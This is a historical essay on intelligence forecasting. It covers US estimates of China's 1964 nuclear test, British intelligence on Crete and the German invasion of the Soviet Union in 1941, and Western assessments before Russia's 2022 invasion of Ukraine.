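The CIA's *Chinese Communist Advanced Weapons Capabilities* (1962) shows how analysts calculated the earliest date for a Chinese test. It was a National Intelligence Estimate, a joint judgement by the American agencies in which any of them could record disagreement in a footnote. China had been building a uranium metal plant with Soviet help, and the analysts inferred that it meant to make plutonium. Based on the early Soviet programme, they assumed the plant would produce 30 tons a month. At that rate,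 by about September 1961 China would have the 200 tons needed to fuel a reactor. The reactor could reach full power early in 1962 and produce enough plutonium for one test about a year later, which made early 1963 the earliest date. But nobody had found a reactor, and the analysts thought China would probably miss this schedule, perhaps by several years.

The Air Force and the Navy both disagreed with the estimate. The Air Force's intelligence chief thought China would probably be able to explode a plutonium device by 1963. His Navy counterpart thought the estimate's schedule was logical in theory, but that there was still too little evidence for a reliable estimate. The Navy was probably right about the evidence, but its footnote did not help officials who needed a date.

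CIA analysts already knew about the key plant, at Lanzhou in north-western China. Photographs from September 1959 showed a building there, 2,000 feet long, that resembled a Soviet gaseous diffusion plant. It had no visible power supply, and the analysts believed that China would have to add a second building to produce weapon-grade uranium. They estimated that China could not do so before 1965, even if work on the second building began at once.

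In the spring of 1963, photographs from U-2 spy planes showed what looked like a small plutonium reactor at Baotou, in Inner Mongolia. In *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, a collection of declassified documents with commentary, Burr (2014) says this discovery encouraged analysts to assume that China would test a plutonium device. But they had made the same assumption a year earlier, before they had found a reactor, so the discovery seems only to have confirmed what they already believed.

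The CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1963), completed that July, dropped the imaginary reactor and based its plutonium estimate on the one at Baotou. The analysts thought this reactor could not have started up before early 1962. The fuel would need a year in the reactor, and cooling it, extracting the plutonium and building a device would take another 9 to 12 months. The earliest date for a test was therefore early 1964, and a normal number of difficulties would postpone it to late 1964 or 1965. The analysts also pushed back their estimate for Lanzhou further, expecting no weapon-grade uranium before 1966 and more probably none until 1968–69, because the plant would need at least twice the floor area and the latest photographs showed only two of a probable 38 transformers in place.

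The range "late 1964 or 1965" included the actual test date, but by luck, because the device China tested did not depend on Baotou. According to Burr, Lanzhou had begun producing weapon-grade uranium by late 1963.

### August 1964: a test site and no plutonium

Photographs taken between 6 and 9 August 1964 convinced the agencies that a suspect facility near Lop Nur, in the deserts of Xinjiang, was a nuclear test site. It had a 325-foot tower with part of a large circle marked out around it, and bunkers under construction. The CIA's *The Chances of an Imminent Communist Chinese Nuclear Explosion* (1964), dated 26 August, correctly judged that the site could be ready in about two months.

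The analysts then estimated when China would have plutonium. Photographs from September 1963 had shown builders still at work around the Baotou reactor, and the site did not look largely complete until March 1964. The analysts therefore moved their estimated start date for the reactor from early 1962, the earliest date in the previous estimate, to late 1963 or, more probably, early 1964. They allowed at least 18 months from start-up to a finished device, which made mid-1965 the earliest date for a test using plutonium from Baotou.

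The CIA analysts thought it "incongruous" that China would prepare a site this far without a device nearly ready, and they offered several explanations. Other parts of the Chinese programme had advanced unevenly, and the government wanted results for political reasons. Lop Nur was remote and China had few qualified scientists, so it might start early to keep problems at the site from delaying the first test. These were sensible reasons why a country without a bomb might still build a test site, and they justified a lower likelihood ratio for the site as evidence. But one of the analysts' examples of uneven progress was the "incomplete" plant at Lanzhou, which was in fact making the uranium for the test, so they were using one result of their mistake to explain away evidence against it.

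The analysts considered that China might have another source of material. A large reactor could have been running since 1962 or 1963 in an area that American cameras had not covered, such as parts of Sichuan, or China could have obtained material abroad. They thought both unlikely. The declassified text does not discuss whether the Lanzhou plant, first photographed five years earlier, might already be working, and the analysts apparently made no allowance for being wrong about it.

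A country can test a device as soon as it has enough plutonium or enough uranium. The analysts had put uranium at 1966 or later, so their forecast depended only on when the reactor at Baotou could supply enough plutonium. Better information about Baotou made that forecast worse. In July 1963 they knew little about when the reactor had started, and their loose range included October 1964. A year later they had better photographs and a later starting date, and they ruled out a test using Baotou's plutonium until the middle of 1965. They were probably right about the plutonium. In November the Defense Intelligence Agency inferred from China's use of uranium alone that China probably had not had enough plutonium for a test.

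### From August to the test

The CIA analysts were tentative. They wrote that China might test before the end of the year, and only "on balance" expected it to wait. Over the next seven weeks, other officials came to think an early test much more likely.

On 11 September the Soviet ambassador in Washington, Anatoly Dobrynin, told an American diplomat that China could test at almost any time. Burr reports that CIA analysts replied in the agency's daily bulletin on 19 September that the weight of American evidence still pointed to a date after 1964, unless China had an undiscovered reactor. But the agency's director, McCone, recalled telling the heads of eight Western European governments in mid-September to expect an explosion within 30 to 60 days, based on evidence from the test site. His account is in *Meeting of the National Security Council* (McCone, 1964), a memorandum he dictated the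 day after the test.

The government was also deciding whether to stop the programme by force. On 15 September, President Johnson and his senior advisers tentatively decided against an unprovoked attack, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Considered ’64 Bombing to Keep China Nuclear-Free*. In April, Robert Johnson of the State Department had warned that an attack could miss important installations and leave China able to test a device anyway. The error about the material made his argument stronger than he knew, because bombing the reactor at Baotou and sparing the supposedly unfinished plant at Lanzhou would probably not have delayed the test.

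By late September State Department officials were preparing for a test as early as China's national day, 1 October. In *The Handling of a Possible Chinese Communist Nuclear Test*, Rostow (1964) proposed that a senior official should say publicly that the United States was expecting one. On 29 September the Secretary of State, Dean Rusk, announced that an explosion "might occur in the near future". His press secretary added anonymously that it could come at any time. The government was preparing the public for a test that autumn even though the formal estimate of 26 August, agreed by its agencies and still in force, was that there would probably not be one.

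On 15 October, Chamberlain (1964) of the CIA's scientific intelligence office reported in *Estimated Imminence of a Chinese Nuclear Test* that preparations at Lop Nur were essentially complete. A double fence now surrounded the tower, and rings of instrument positions extended as far as 33,000 feet from it. Flights to and from the area had stopped when the site was nearly finished and resumed in late September, perhaps for final preparations. The speed of the work suggested a test fairly soon, since nobody would want to fix the layout of a first experiment long before carrying it out. Chamberlain withdrew the August judgement, said a test could occur at any time, and expected one within six to eight months at the latest.

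Chamberlain also revised the plutonium estimate. A second look at the photographs of Baotou showed that the reactor had adequate electrical power by March 1963, so it might have started earlier than the August estimate allowed. If it had started that month, the minimum of 18 months would have ended in September 1964, just in time. He also mentioned a possible second reactor near Yumen, but still excluded Lanzhou because it was "only partially complete". Analysts had used the test site to correct the date, and the corrected date seemed to require more plutonium, so they looked for ways China could have it and moved away from a view of Baotou that was probably right.

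### Explaining the uranium

China tested the device the next day. The explosion probably yielded 19 kilotons, roughly as much as the first American bombs. The explosion alone did not show American officials which material China had used.

McCone therefore attributed the test to plutonium when he briefed the National Security Council on 17 October. The Baotou reactor could produce about 10 kilograms a year, but it had probably started too recently to have made enough. The suspected reactor at Yumen could add 30 to 35 kilograms if it had been running since 1962, although photographs had not shown it in operation. Together they would provide enough for six or seven crude devices a year, at about 6 kilograms each. He expected Lanzhou to start up in two or three years.

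The Air Force then analysed radioactive debris that the wind had carried from the explosion, and found uranium-235. *The Chinese Nuclear Weapons Program* (Burr, 2000) describes analysts and scientists as startled by this. They were also surprised by the implosion design, in which explosives compress the nuclear core. The chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission later called the device more sophisticated than the uranium bomb dropped on Hiroshima.

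The plutonium explanation lasted at most about two weeks after the test. By 2 November *The Chinese Test* (Hughes, 1964), a report by the head of the State Department's intelligence bureau, already treated the use of uranium as public knowledge. Hughes explained that the agencies had not expected uranium for two reasons. Photographs from September 1963 showed the Lanzhou building looking complete and ready to run, but analysts judged that it was not running. Most experts, though not all, also believed before the test that this building alone could not enrich uranium to weapon grade.

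Hughes considered several possible sources of the uranium. The Lanzhou plant might have produced enough on its own in the year or so since it started, but the experts considered that "only just feasible". The Soviet Union might have supplied the uranium before it fell out with China, but China had publicly complained that the Soviets had refused to provide even a sample bomb. A second diffusion plant would have needed about 100 megawatts of electricity, which was hard to reconcile with what analysts knew of the Chinese grid. Hughes thought an electromagnetic plant, which separates the isotopes with magnetic fields, was a better possibility because reconnaissance photographs might not have shown it.

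On 24 November the DIA's *An Assessment of the Chicom Ability to Produce and Deliver Nuclear Weapons* (1964) came closer to the answer. Its analysts tended to believe that the uranium came from Lanzhou, where China could have enriched it to weapon grade in batches. They had no evidence of any other enrichment plant. But in their joint estimate of February 1965, the CIA's *Communist China's Advanced Weapons Program* (1965), the agencies thought it most likely that China had partly enriched the uranium at Lanzhou and finished enriching it by the electromagnetic process.

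That explanation was still the agencies' agreed view nearly four months after the test, and it was probably wrong. Burr, relying on a later history of the Chinese programme by John Lewis and Xue Litai, names Lanzhou as the source of the uranium, but adds that China also had a centrifuge programme whose contribution remains unclear. The analysts had twice kept the belief that Lanzhou's one building could not supply the material for a bomb, and assumed instead that it came from a plant nobody had confirmed. In October this was a working reactor at Yumen, and by February it was an electromagnetic separator.

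The source of the uranium determined how many bombs China could build next. In 1963 the CIA had expected Baotou to produce one or two crude weapons a year. After the test, Hughes wrote that estimates of China's future capability could range from very low, if the Soviet Union had supplied enough uranium for one or two devices, to very high, if China had another enrichment plant. The agencies had corrected their estimate of the test date before the explosion, but they still could not say how large an arsenal to expect.

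### Whose timing was right

Whether the estimates were right depends on the month they were made and on how precise a forecast has to be. The table compares the main forecasts with the actual date of the test.

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | Expected date of the test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 1962 | CIA, with other agencies | Probably after 1963, perhaps by several years | Consistent, but very broad |
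| April 1962 | Air Force, in a footnote | By 1963 | Too early |
| December 1962 | Air Force, dissenting from a draft estimate | 1963–1964 | Right |
| July 1963 | CIA, with other agencies | Late 1964 or 1965, given normal difficulties | Right |
| 26 August 1964 | CIA, with other agencies | On balance, after the end of 1964 | Wrong |
| Mid-September 1964 | McCone, by his own later account | Mid-October to mid-November 1964 | Right |
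| 29 September 1964 | Rusk | Possibly in the near future | Right, but with no date or probability |
| 15 October 1964 | Chamberlain | At any time, and within six to eight months | Right, one day before |

The Air Force made one of the better forecasts. Burr reports that it strongly dissented from the draft estimate of December 1962, which called a test possible in 1963 but more likely some years later. The agencies never completed the draft because they decided to wait for more evidence. The Air Force had a reputation for alarm, partly because of its estimates of Soviet missiles, but that would have been a poor reason to dismiss this forecast. After the Chinese test, McCone worried about the Air Force's view that China would soon be able to deliver bombs by missile.

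But its estimate spanned two years, and eight months earlier its intelligence chief had predicted a test in 1963. He had also expected a plutonium device. A service that usually expects threats early will be right when one does come early, so we can't tell from this case alone whether the estimate reflected that tendency or good judgement.

McCone's forecast is the most impressive in the table but the least well documented, because he described it only after he knew the result. Dobrynin had said much the same a few days earlier, without giving a time frame. Chamberlain's dated memorandum survives, but it came too late to be of much use as a warning.

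Officials' September warning seems to have been useful even though they were wrong about the bomb's material. On the day of the test, President Johnson could refer to Rusk's announcement, and he issued a calm statement. The State Department found no panic in East Asia except in Taiwan. Burr attributes this lack of panic partly to American efforts to prepare governments and the public, which did not depend on whether the bomb contained plutonium or uranium.

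### How much one case can support

The Chinese test is good evidence that an error in one part of an assessment can cause an error in another. A mistake about one factory led the analysts to the wrong date, and they corrected the date using different evidence, without discovering the mistake. Someone who knew only that American officials had publicly expected the test could easily have concluded that those officials understood the Chinese programme.

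The Chinese case fits the pattern of Ukraine only loosely. The Americans underestimated China's ability to enrich uranium, whereas many Western officials overestimated the Russian army. The agencies' last joint estimate before the test also got the date wrong, so the case counts as a partly correct assessment only if one judges the government by what its officials believed in the final weeks.

Burr describes American intelligence both underestimating and overestimating China in the following years, so the 1964 case does not establish a general tendency to underestimate it. American intelligence failed to notice that China had begun to deploy medium-range missiles in 1966, but it predicted intercontinental missiles by about 1971, and China did not have them in service until 1981. Historians have also studied the 1964 test closely because it surprised people, and cases selected for surprise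 cannot be used to calculate how often such estimates fail.

It is hard to say how badly the August analysts did, because they gave no probability. If "on balance" meant 60%, they put the chance of a test that year at 40%, which would have been a reasonable basis for preparing for one. Their treatment of Lanzhou is easier to criticise. Some experts doubted the majority's view that one building was not enough, but the declassified text of the August estimate does not mention this disagreement. Mentioning it would have shown readers that the predicted date depended on a disputed technical judgement, even if nobody could have known in August that the minority was right.

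## Wartime records from 1941: Crete and the German invasion of the Soviet Union

British intelligence foresaw two German attacks in the spring of 1941. By 19 May, the day before the airborne invasion of Crete, codebreakers had learned the targets, most of the method and the probable date. They overestimated the force that would come by sea, and the general defending the island kept troops near the coast when he needed them at an airfield. Before the invasion of the Soviet Union on 22 June, the British knew that an attack was coming, but they expected the Soviet Union to last only a few weeks.

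### What the codebreakers learned

Germany overran mainland Greece in April 1941, and many of the British, Australian and New Zealand troops there escaped to Crete without their heavy weapons. On 30 April Major-General Bernard Freyberg, who commanded the New Zealand forces, took over the island's defence. His best information came from Ultra, the British name for intelligence from German radio messages enciphered on the Enigma machine. Codebreakers at Bletchley Park read the German air force's messages, and officers there turned them into short reports for commanders.

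*The Fall of Crete 1941* (Bliss, 2006) reprints the reports sent to the island. On 6 May Bletchley Park reported that German preparations would probably be complete on 17 May. Parachutists would seize the airfields at Maleme, Retimo and Heraklion. Fighters and dive-bombers would move in, more troops would land in transport aircraft, and guns, supplies and further troops would follow by sea. On 16 May the codebreakers reported a postponement to 19 May at the earliest. Early on 19 May they thought the attack might come the next day, as it did.

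*The Battle of Crete 1941*, a sceptical study of what Ultra contributed, notes that the early reports gave 17 May as the date when preparations would end but gave no date for the attack. Anyone who read 17 May as a forecast of the invasion would have been three days out, although the codebreakers had correctly described the plan as it then stood. The codebreakers also missed some of the method, expecting gliders only in the later flights, but about 70 landed at the start. The British apparently did not know that the transport aircraft would return to Greece for a second wave and drop it at Retimo and Heraklion that afternoon.

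### The size of the force

The Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), which prepared combined assessments for the British government, expected simultaneous attacks from the air and the sea. It estimated 3,000 to 4,000 airborne troops in the first sortie, with several sorties a day. Freyberg (1941), in *General Freyberg to the Prime Minister of New Zealand*, passed this on to his government on 1 May. The committee gave no number for the sea landing. It thought Germany had ample troops and shipping, so the scale would depend on how many ships could evade the Royal Navy. This reasoning was sensible, but it gave Freyberg no upper limit to plan for.

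On 7 May the Air Ministry's director of intelligence estimated that Germany could drop up to 12,000 parachutists on the first day. A longer report on 13 May put the whole force at 30,000 to 35,000 men, including 10,000 who would come by sea. The table compares these forecasts with figures from Bliss, from *The Battle of Crete 1941* and from *The Loss of Crete*, a chapter of the British official history.

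| | British forecast | German force |
|---|---|---|
| First airborne sortie | 3,000–4,000 men | About 6,000 |
| Airborne troops on the first day | Up to 12,000 | About 9,500 |
| Transport aircraft | 450, possibly 600 | About 520 |
| Bombers and fighters | 885 in the Balkans, for all purposes | 666, not all serviceable |
| Troops sent by sea | 10,000 | About 6,300 in two convoys, neither of which arrived in time to matter |
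| Whole force | 30,000–35,000 | About 22,000 by air, or 28,000–29,000 with those sent by sea |

*The Battle of Crete 1941* calls the forecast of German numbers quite wrong, because only about 22,000 men landed. That seems harsh for the total, since the forecast concerned the force Germany was assembling. Including the men in the convoys, it was too high by between 3% and 25%. The forecast for troops arriving by sea is harder to defend. It was too high by a factor of about 1.6, and most of the men who sailed were lightly equipped and travelled in caiques, small local sailing vessels.

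The British drew their knowledge of the German plan and their force estimates from different kinds of evidence. Codebreakers had read the sequence of operations in German messages, while British officers had worked out many of the numbers from the aircraft they believed Germany had in the region. The Air Ministry's estimate of 7 May stated that its figures were maximums. The report of 13 May mixed intercepted orders with other material, and Perlberg (1992), in *Intelligence Lessons Learned from the Battle for Crete May 1941*, says it remained uncertain whether its force figures were German plans or British projections. Freyberg had good reason to trust these reports, but he could not tell which numbers were as reliable as the list of airfields.

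Some of the excess probably came from counting both a division and its replacement. The report of 13 May listed three mountain regiments and said that the airborne force probably also included the 22nd Division. The Germans had brought in the mountain troops to replace the 22nd Division, which they could not move from Romania over the crowded supply routes. The U.S. Army's *Air-Borne Invasion of Crete*, an intelligence report based largely on interviews with participants, made the same mistake after the battle. It stated that Germany had flown 35,000 men to the island, including 9,000 from the 22nd Division. The British forecast would have looked almost perfect when checked against that report.

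An ambiguous correction may also have made the landing by sea look larger. On 7 May Bletchley Park reported that anti-aircraft units, further troops and supplies would travel by sea, and then added: "Also three mountain regiments thought more likely than third mountain regiment." This addition corrected a number in the previous day's report, but a reader could easily think that three regiments were coming by ship. The summary of the plan in Perlberg includes them in the seaborne force. The Germans meant to fly most of the mountain troops in. We do not know how Freyberg read the correction.

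### The expected landing and the defence of Maleme

On 3 May Freyberg ordered his commanders to expect parachutists and transport aircraft at the airfields, and landings on beaches near them or near the harbour at Suda Bay. A third of each airfield's defenders were to hold the landing ground and the rest were to wait outside the area of the first attack. He had about 42,500 men, but only about half were properly formed infantry. They had few radios and little transport, so they would be hard to move once the fighting began.

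Stubbs, in *Indefensible?*, counts 7,702 New Zealand soldiers in the Maleme sector but only 620 at the airfield itself. The brigade responsible for it had spread four battalions along about five miles of coast, and nobody held the ground west of the Tavronitis river, at the airfield's western edge. Richter (2013), in *Operation Mercury, the Invasion of Crete*, considers this gap the decisive mistake. The sector's commander, Brigadier Puttick, claimed he had no troops to spare for it. Stubbs, a retired RAF officer defending the airmen against blame for the defeat, finds this odd because the British had identified the airfield as a main target.

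German troops landed in and around the dry riverbed on the morning of 20 May. By evening the battalion commander at the airfield had lost touch with much of his unit and believed more than half of it was gone. He withdrew during the night. Transport aircraft began landing mountain troops under artillery fire the next afternoon, and by 5 p.m. the Germans held the airfield.

Freyberg agreed to counter-attack that night with two battalions, but he feared a landing from the sea and did not want to weaken the area around Canea, further east, more than he had to, so one of the battalions had to wait there until Australians arrived to replace it. German aircraft bombed the Australians on the road, so the attack started late, at 3.30 a.m., and reached the airfield in daylight, where mortar and machine-gun fire stopped it.

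While the New Zealanders waited to attack, they could see gunfire out at sea, where the Royal Navy was destroying the first German convoy, which was carrying 2,300 men to the beach at Maleme. Freyberg had been right to expect a landing at about that time, but he needed a better idea of its size and its chances of getting past the navy. Even a correct report of how many men were sailing would not have been an estimate of how many would land. If 10,000 men were sailing and the navy had an even chance of stopping each convoy, for example, the expected number ashore would have been 5,000.

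With a better estimate, commanders might have released a battalion sooner. It is less clear that a better estimate would have saved the airfield, because the first night's withdrawal had other causes, including cut telephone lines, late reinforcements and German control of the air.

### Did Freyberg misread the decrypts?

The historian Antony Beevor argued in 1991 that Freyberg had misunderstood Ultra and failed to adjust his defence. Richter accepts Beevor's account that Freyberg's superiors told him the information came from an agent. On this view, Freyberg did not fully trust it and relied on his experience at Gallipoli, where the Allies had landed from the sea in 1915. Perlberg also thinks Freyberg gave too much weight to the threat from the sea, but points out that nobody had ever captured an island from the air, so the decrypts had to overcome a strong prior expectation. Freyberg also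 had no trained intelligence officer, and secrecy rules prevented him from discussing the decrypts with his staff.

His son Paul replied in *The truth about Crete*, a 1991 letter to The Spectator. He wrote that General Wavell, the British commander in the Middle East, had told his father about Ultra on 30 April but had forbidden him to act on information from Ultra alone. On 11 May Freyberg learned that the initial assault would come entirely by air and that the seaborne force would arrive later. He asked to move troops from the beaches to the airfields, but Wavell refused on 13 May because the authorities in London would rather lose Crete than risk exposing Ultra.

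The evidence for this account is uneven. Paul Freyberg had a letter from Wavell, dated 8 May 1941, that he said showed his father knew about Ultra and was not allowed to mention it to others in Crete. There was a standing rule against acting on Ultra alone. But the story of the request and the refusal comes at least partly from what Freyberg's father told him shortly before his father's death in 1963, more than twenty years after the battle.

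Even a strict ban would leave much unexplained. The JIC had warned of an airborne attack, and Freyberg's order of 3 May already named the three airfields. According to Stubbs, Freyberg told Puttick that day to strengthen the defence of Maleme, but nobody made significant changes in the next 17 days. In early May Freyberg told Churchill that he was not anxious about an airborne attack alone, but that one combined with a landing from the sea would be difficult. That sounds like his real opinion, at least before the fuller reports arrived.

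An assessment that his headquarters issued on 12 May also counts against the charge that he simply prepared for the wrong kind of invasion. The assessment, reproduced in *The Battle of Crete 1941*, stated that the entire German plan depended on capturing the airfields and that beach landings would be secondary. It was badly wrong about the numbers, though. It predicted about 500 parachutists at each airfield in the first sortie, and then 5,000 men in transport aircraft within half an hour, but nearly all the Germans who landed on the first day came by parachute or glider.

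Bliss, a New Zealand army officer, concludes that Freyberg was not to blame for the loss of Crete. He attributes it more to German air power, the lack of radios and subordinates who failed to counter-attack, though he criticises the gap at the Tavronitis and thinks Freyberg may have made too much of the security restrictions. *The Battle of Crete 1941* places more blame on the intelligence, arguing that the assessment of 12 May seriously misled Freyberg. On balance, Freyberg probably understood that the main attack would come by air, but believed from the reports he received that a large force would follow by sea. He can still be criticised for holding back troops to meet that force after the Germans had reached the airfield.

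Secrecy makes a firmer conclusion difficult. Freyberg burned the decrypts after reading them. Britain did not release the Ultra material until 1974, and *The Loss of Crete* attributes the warning to preparations the Germans could not hide, without mentioning codebreaking. A decrypt that survives in an archive may never have reached the commander. On 21 May, for example, Bletchley Park reported that the Germans believed Maleme airfield was usable, and noted that it had not informed Freyberg.

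Historians who knew the German plan could recognise the accurate lines in the decrypts more easily than Freyberg could. John Keegan, for example, wrote that the report of 13 May revealed the timing of the attack, but it gave only the date by which preparations would be complete.

### The German count of the garrison

The Germans greatly underestimated the number of soldiers defending Crete. The U.S. Army report quotes a German assessment of 19 May that the island held three infantry battalions and no Greek troops, and that the soldiers who had escaped from southern Greece had gone on to Egypt. The order of battle in Bliss lists 18 regular British, Australian and New Zealand infantry battalions, as well as Greek regiments and improvised units. The Germans undercounted the regular battalions by a factor of six, although some of these were well below strength, and missed about 10,000 Greek soldiers.

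German aircraft had photographed Crete repeatedly. But Freyberg had ordered his troops to stay under cover and not to fire at aircraft unless the enemy had found and attacked them or an aircraft was about to land. If a garrison hides well, a photograph showing few soldiers is almost as likely with 40,000 men on the island as with 5,000. Such a photograph is therefore weak evidence of a small garrison, and the Germans seem to have given it far too much weight.

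The Germans had planned to land their parachutists mostly where there were no defenders, but many came down among the defenders. They suffered more than 1,800 casualties on the first day, and by nightfall they had taken none of the three airfields they had expected to capture. They won because they controlled the air and kept landing aircraft at Maleme despite their losses. The Germans had misjudged their opponent's strength by much more than the defenders had and still won, so the result is a poor guide to whose intelligence was better.

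### How long the Soviet Union would last

British intelligence was slow to accept that Germany would attack the Soviet Union. For much of the spring, the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC) thought Germany was massing troops in the east to force concessions from Stalin. By the usual account, it concluded only on 12 June, ten days before the invasion, that Hitler had decided to attack. British estimates that month were that Germany would need between three and six weeks to occupy Ukraine and reach Moscow.

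The pessimism had some basis. Stalin had killed or dismissed much of the Red Army's senior leadership in 1937 and 1938, and the army had fought badly against Finland in the winter of 1939–40. But the evidence that finally convinced the JIC that Germany would attack concerned German decisions and movements, and it would have looked much the same whether the Soviet Union was going to last six weeks or four years.

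The German staff made a similar mistake while planning the campaign. On 11 August 1941, seven weeks into the invasion, General Franz Halder, chief of the army's general staff, wrote in his diary that the Germans had at first expected about 200 Soviet divisions and had by then counted 360. He thought many were poorly armed and led, but he wrote that whenever the Germans destroyed a dozen, the Russians put up another dozen.

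Halder's two figures cover different things. The Red Army had about 300 divisions when the invasion began, many of them incomplete, so the Germans had both undercounted the existing army and failed to foresee how quickly it would grow. The second mistake can matter much more. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an army loses 40 divisions a week. If it starts with 200, it will last five weeks, and if it starts with 360, it will last nine. If it starts with 200 but raises 20 new ones a week, it will last ten weeks, and if it raises 40 it will not run out. Real losses depend on how the war goes, but the example shows why the British and the Germans could not have predicted how long Soviet resistance would last, even with a perfect order of battle.

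On Crete, the British had to estimate the strength of an existing force for a battle that would last days. They got its rough size right, and better access to German orders would have corrected much of their error about the attack by sea. Intercepted orders could not have shown how long the Soviet Union would hold out, because that depended on reserves, factories, distance and whether the government kept control after terrible defeats. The 2022 forecasts that Kyiv would fall in days were also judgements about how long a country would hold out.

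The British estimate is easy to judge too harshly now. The German army took around three million prisoners in 1941 and was close to Moscow in December. As with the American estimate of August 1964, it is hard to say how bad the forecast was, because the analysts gave a number of weeks without a probability.

The fighting quickly provided new evidence. Lytton (2012), in a thesis on British aid to the Soviet Union, finds that within weeks of the invasion British leaders expected the Soviets to resist for a long time. Britain then increasingly committed itself to sending supplies, and had sent a substantial amount before the Allies met in Moscow that autumn to agree on a larger programme.

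## Reviews after the invasion of Ukraine in 2022

The governments that expected Kyiv to fall within days in 2022 had correctly foreseen Russia's attack. The British had likewise foreseen Germany's attack on the Soviet Union in 1941 but expected the Soviet Union to collapse. Officials have since testified about the 2022 forecasts and talked at length to reporters, and scholars have published competing reviews. But the agencies' written estimates are still secret, so it is often hard to tell what an agency formally concluded from what one official remembers.

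### The build-up, the plan and the decision

American agencies became worried in April 2021, when Russia moved an unusual number of troops towards Ukraine. The White House thought it had defused the crisis at a summit in June, but by September the signs looked worse. *Out of the Shadows* (Jones, 2026), a US Army War College monograph on how the United States shared its intelligence, describes the briefing that advisers gave President Biden in mid-October. The advisers used intercepts, human sources and satellite photographs to describe a Russian plan for a winter attack on several fronts. Two forces would come from the north to take Kyiv, and Russian military intelligence would eliminate President Zelensky. A third force would advance from the east to the Dnieper river, and a fourth would come out of Crimea.

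The estimates of Russian troop numbers were also good. *Intelligence warning in the Ukraine war, Autumn 2021* (Gustafson, Lomas and Wagner, 2024) reports that in early December American officials believed Russia had 70,000 troops in place and could have up to 175,000 early in the new year. By February, estimates of the actual force ranged from about 150,000 to 200,000. British officials noticed that units from a September exercise had stayed in Belarus with large stocks of ammunition, and American officials watched medical supplies, including blood, move towards the border. The blood was strong evidence that Russia intended to attack, because an army has little reason to move blood if it only wants to frighten its neighbour.

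The predicted dates were less accurate. Officials thought an invasion likely on 20 January, Biden told allies it could come on 16 February, and other sources expected it before the Winter Olympics ended on 20 February. Russia attacked on 24 February. The later forecasts were only days out, close enough for most purposes, but the agencies had already been wrong at least once by then, and some allies had noticed.

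Officials also disagreed about whether Putin had decided to attack. William Burns, the director of the CIA, went to Moscow in early November to warn him and, according to Jones, came home believing that he already had. In December Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the intelligence showed that Putin had not yet decided, and Gustafson and colleagues report that this view remained dominant into January. Biden did not say he was convinced that Putin would attack until the last week before the invasion.

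These accounts may be compatible. Burns may have been giving a personal impression, or Putin may have decided to prepare an invasion months before he decided to order it. Gustafson and colleagues credit the agencies with correctly judging that Putin would decide at the last minute, but nobody can check this without evidence from inside the Kremlin. The American response did not depend on that judgement. By the end of November the administration had briefed its allies and was already planning for several kinds of Russian attack.

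### Kyiv in 72 hours

American officials expected most of the Russian plan to work. The advisers who briefed Biden in October 2021 estimated that the northern forces would take Kyiv in a few days. Two weeks before the invasion, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, reportedly told members of Congress that the city could fall within 72 hours. Oleksiy Danilov, the secretary of Ukraine's security council, recalled hearing that Russia would conquer the country in four to five days.

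These officials had different views on whether Ukrainians would fight. Jones reports that Milley and his colleagues had no doubt that Ukrainians would resist, a point stressed in the October briefing. They expected the resistance to fail because Russia had far more troops and weapons, and they had questions about Zelensky's leadership. Lieutenant General Scott Berrier, who headed the Defense Intelligence Agency, was more pessimistic. He later said he had questioned Ukraine's will to fight and that this had been a bad assessment.

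The Russians failed to destroy Ukraine's air defences, and they lost some of their best troops in an airborne assault on Hostomel airport, just outside Kyiv. They had prepared supplies for no more than about four days, and they held back artillery and air strikes to avoid damaging infrastructure. Some soldiers had packed dress uniforms for a parade. After a few weeks the Ukrainians forced them to retreat from Kyiv.

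Gustafson and colleagues report that in October 2021 intelligence officials assessed that *the Russians believed* they could take Kyiv in 72 hours. By February an American general was giving the same figure as his own view of what could happen. He may have reached it independently, or a correct report about Russian expectations may have gradually turned into an American forecast. Good access to an enemy's plan carries this risk because the plan contains the enemy's own estimate of what it can do. Russia's estimate rested on the belief that Ukraine would barely resist, and Russian intelligence officers had strong reasons to tell Putin what he wanted to hear.

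American officials also told journalists that 5,000 to 25,000 Ukrainian soldiers and 3,000 to 10,000 Russian soldiers were likely to die. By August 2023 they were privately putting the Russian dead at 120,000. That figure is not a fair test of the forecast, which was for a fairly quick invasion, because it covers eighteen months of war. But the gap does show that the forecast range covered only uncertainty about losses in the war officials expected, not the possibility of a different war.

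The United States does not seem to have published an official review of its error in estimating capability. A month into the war, the American commander in Europe, General Tod Wolters, said there could have been an intelligence gap and that a review was likely. At a Senate hearing in May 2022, Senator Angus King reminded Berrier that officials had told senators to expect Kyiv to fall in three days and Ukraine in two weeks. Berrier replied that the intelligence community had done a great job and had focused on the Russian forces. King said that if Berrier would not concede there had been a problem, that was itself a problem.

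Berrier defended the whole assessment by pointing to its best part. Jones's monograph is also mainly about the part that succeeded. Its two main lessons are about when to publish intelligence and how the agencies adapted after 2014, and neither would help an analyst estimate how well an army fights.

### People who doubted the invasion

Several of those who wrongly dismissed the warning had a better idea of how hard the invasion would be than those who gave it. When the Americans briefed NATO ambassadors in November 2021, French and German officials said that Russia would struggle to occupy Ukraine with the forces it had near the border. French military intelligence thought that conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous cost" and that Russia had other options. It changed its mind only on the evening before the attack. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, thought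 until January that a full invasion was unlikely because the costs and risks to Russia were too high.

They were right that an invasion would harm Russia badly but wrongly assumed that Putin saw this too. Israeli analysts had made a similar mistake in 1973, when they inferred from Egypt's military weakness that it would not attack. In 2022 the analysts who were more accurate about Russia's prospects were less accurate about its intent. The Americans probably avoided this error because they had direct evidence of Putin's plan and did not have to infer his intentions from what would have been sensible.

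Ukraine's own assessment was wrong in a different way. Its officials expected the main attack in the Donbas, the eastern region where the two sides had been fighting since 2014. They thought the Russian force north of Kyiv was a diversion, because it was too small to surround and capture the city and the terrain was bad for an offensive. They were right about the size of the force and the terrain, but the Russians attacked there anyway. Because Ukraine had prepared for the Donbas, Russia began with a 12 to 1 advantage in the north and surprised the defenders at Hostomel. Combining the American view of the route with the Ukrainian view of the force would have produced a good forecast that Russia would attack Kyiv with too few troops to take it.

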